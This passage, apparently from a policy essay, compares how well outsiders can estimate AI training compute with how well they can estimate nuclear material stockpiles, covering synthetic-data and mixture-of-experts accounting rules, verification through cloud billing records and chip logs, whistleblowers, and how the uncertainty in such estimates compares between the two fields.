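In the earlier synthetic-data example, including the compute used by a larger model to generate two trillion tokens raised the smaller model's total from 1.5×10²⁵ to 1.9×10²⁵ FLOP. If the larger model generated ten times as much text and the developer discarded 90 percent of it, generating the text took 4×10²⁵ FLOP and the total becomes 5.5×10²⁵. An outsider who knew the size of both models and every token in the final dataset would still estimate 1.9×10²⁵ FLOP, about a third of the true total.

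The Commission's rules also differ from some of the advice it received. If a developer trains ten models with 10²⁵ FLOP each and combines them into one mixture-of-experts model, the Commission counts the compute used to train all ten, which gives 10²⁶ FLOP. Erben and colleagues recommended counting only the largest part, or 10²⁵ FLOP, so two analysts with the same information could differ tenfold if they followed different rules. Erben and colleagues acknowledged that developers could use their rule to hide compute.

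### Physical constants and changing methods

The physics behind the nuclear estimates does not change. A reactor that made 0.9 grams of plutonium per megawatt-day in the 1950s would make the same amount today with the same fuel and operation, and the formula for separative work applies to every kind of enrichment plant. When new documents about an old reactor appear, analysts can put the revised power figures or dates into the old calculation.

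Compute analysts have to update their assumptions much more often than nuclear analysts, because AI developers keep changing their chips, number formats and training methods. But compute analysts can look up a chip's speed, and counting a model's operations is straightforward once they know how the developer trained it.

A model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP today can be much more capable than one trained with the same amount a few years ago, whereas the IAEA still counts 8 kg of plutonium as enough for a first bomb, as it did in 1996. Even an exact compute figure is a weaker guide to what a model can do than an exact plutonium figure is to how many bombs a country could build. Because the capability associated with a given amount of compute changes, Erben and colleagues recommend using compute thresholds to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and revising the thresholds as the technology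 changes.

### Material and records

Inspectors can weigh old plutonium and uranium, but they would depend mostly on records to check a training run. Even the developer's total is approximate. Erben and colleagues note that software and hardware details affect how many operations the chips actually perform.

Records can still be good evidence, especially if several organisations hold them. Cloud companies keep data on their customers' chips and usage for billing, and regulators could compare these with a developer's report. The check is weaker if the developer and the cloud company belong to the same group, as at Google.

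Detailed records are also harder to fake than a single total. North Korea reportedly gave the United States 18,000 pages of records from its plutonium program in 2008, and IPFM argues that it would be very difficult to falsify so many pages consistently. Detailed chip logs could be similarly hard to fake. But Erben and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips has a hardware failure about every 30 minutes, which would make its logs unwieldy. They suggest that regulators consider accepting the average utilization, the average number of working chips, and the total running time, which would be easier to review but also easier to fake.

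### State and company secrets

Governments can punish people severely for revealing nuclear secrets, as Israel did with Vanunu. Even so, IPFM argues that hiding a significant amount of material from a disarmament agreement would involve hundreds of officials, scientists, engineers and guards, any of whom could report it. AI companies also have large staffs, and EU law protects people who report violations of the AI Act. Outsiders can also get information from the companies' investors, chip suppliers and cloud providers.

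Financial information can be detailed without revealing the compute used for any one model. In Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Josh You puts Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure from July to September 2026 at just under $10 billion. If all of that went on chips at $2 per H100-hour, it would pay for about 5 billion hours. Anthropic could easily have afforded a training run of either 10²⁶ or 10²⁷ FLOP, since at 40 percent utilization the smaller would need about 1.4 percent of those hours (70 million) and the larger about 14 percent.

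### Whether compute is easier to estimate

The case that compute is easier to estimate than nuclear stockpiles is strongest for a company's total computing power. The top of Epoch's 90 percent range for OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 is 1.8 times the bottom. The ratio is 1.3 for SpaceXAI and 2.5 for Google DeepMind. IPFM's ranges for HEU have similar ratios, from 1.2 for Russia to 2.2 for Pakistan. Epoch reached this precision for a single recent date, without the decades of research behind the nuclear estimates, because it could use published chip speeds, power figures and financial reports.

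The case that training compute is harder to estimate than nuclear stockpiles is strongest for a single closed model. The analyst has to find out how much of a company's computing went into one training run, and developers have little reason to disclose it. Guesses based on common assumptions were wrong by a factor of two to three even for open models whose chips were publicly known. For Claude and GPT-4.5, analysts' own estimates have differed by a factor of four or more.

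Nuclear analysts also have more time to correct their mistakes. IPFM narrowed its estimates for Russia using technical articles and memoirs that appeared long after the Soviet Union had stopped making HEU for weapons, when most of the material still existed. If frontier training compute keeps growing fivefold a year and an estimate for a frontier model takes two years to correct, the newest models by then will have used 25 times as much compute as that model.
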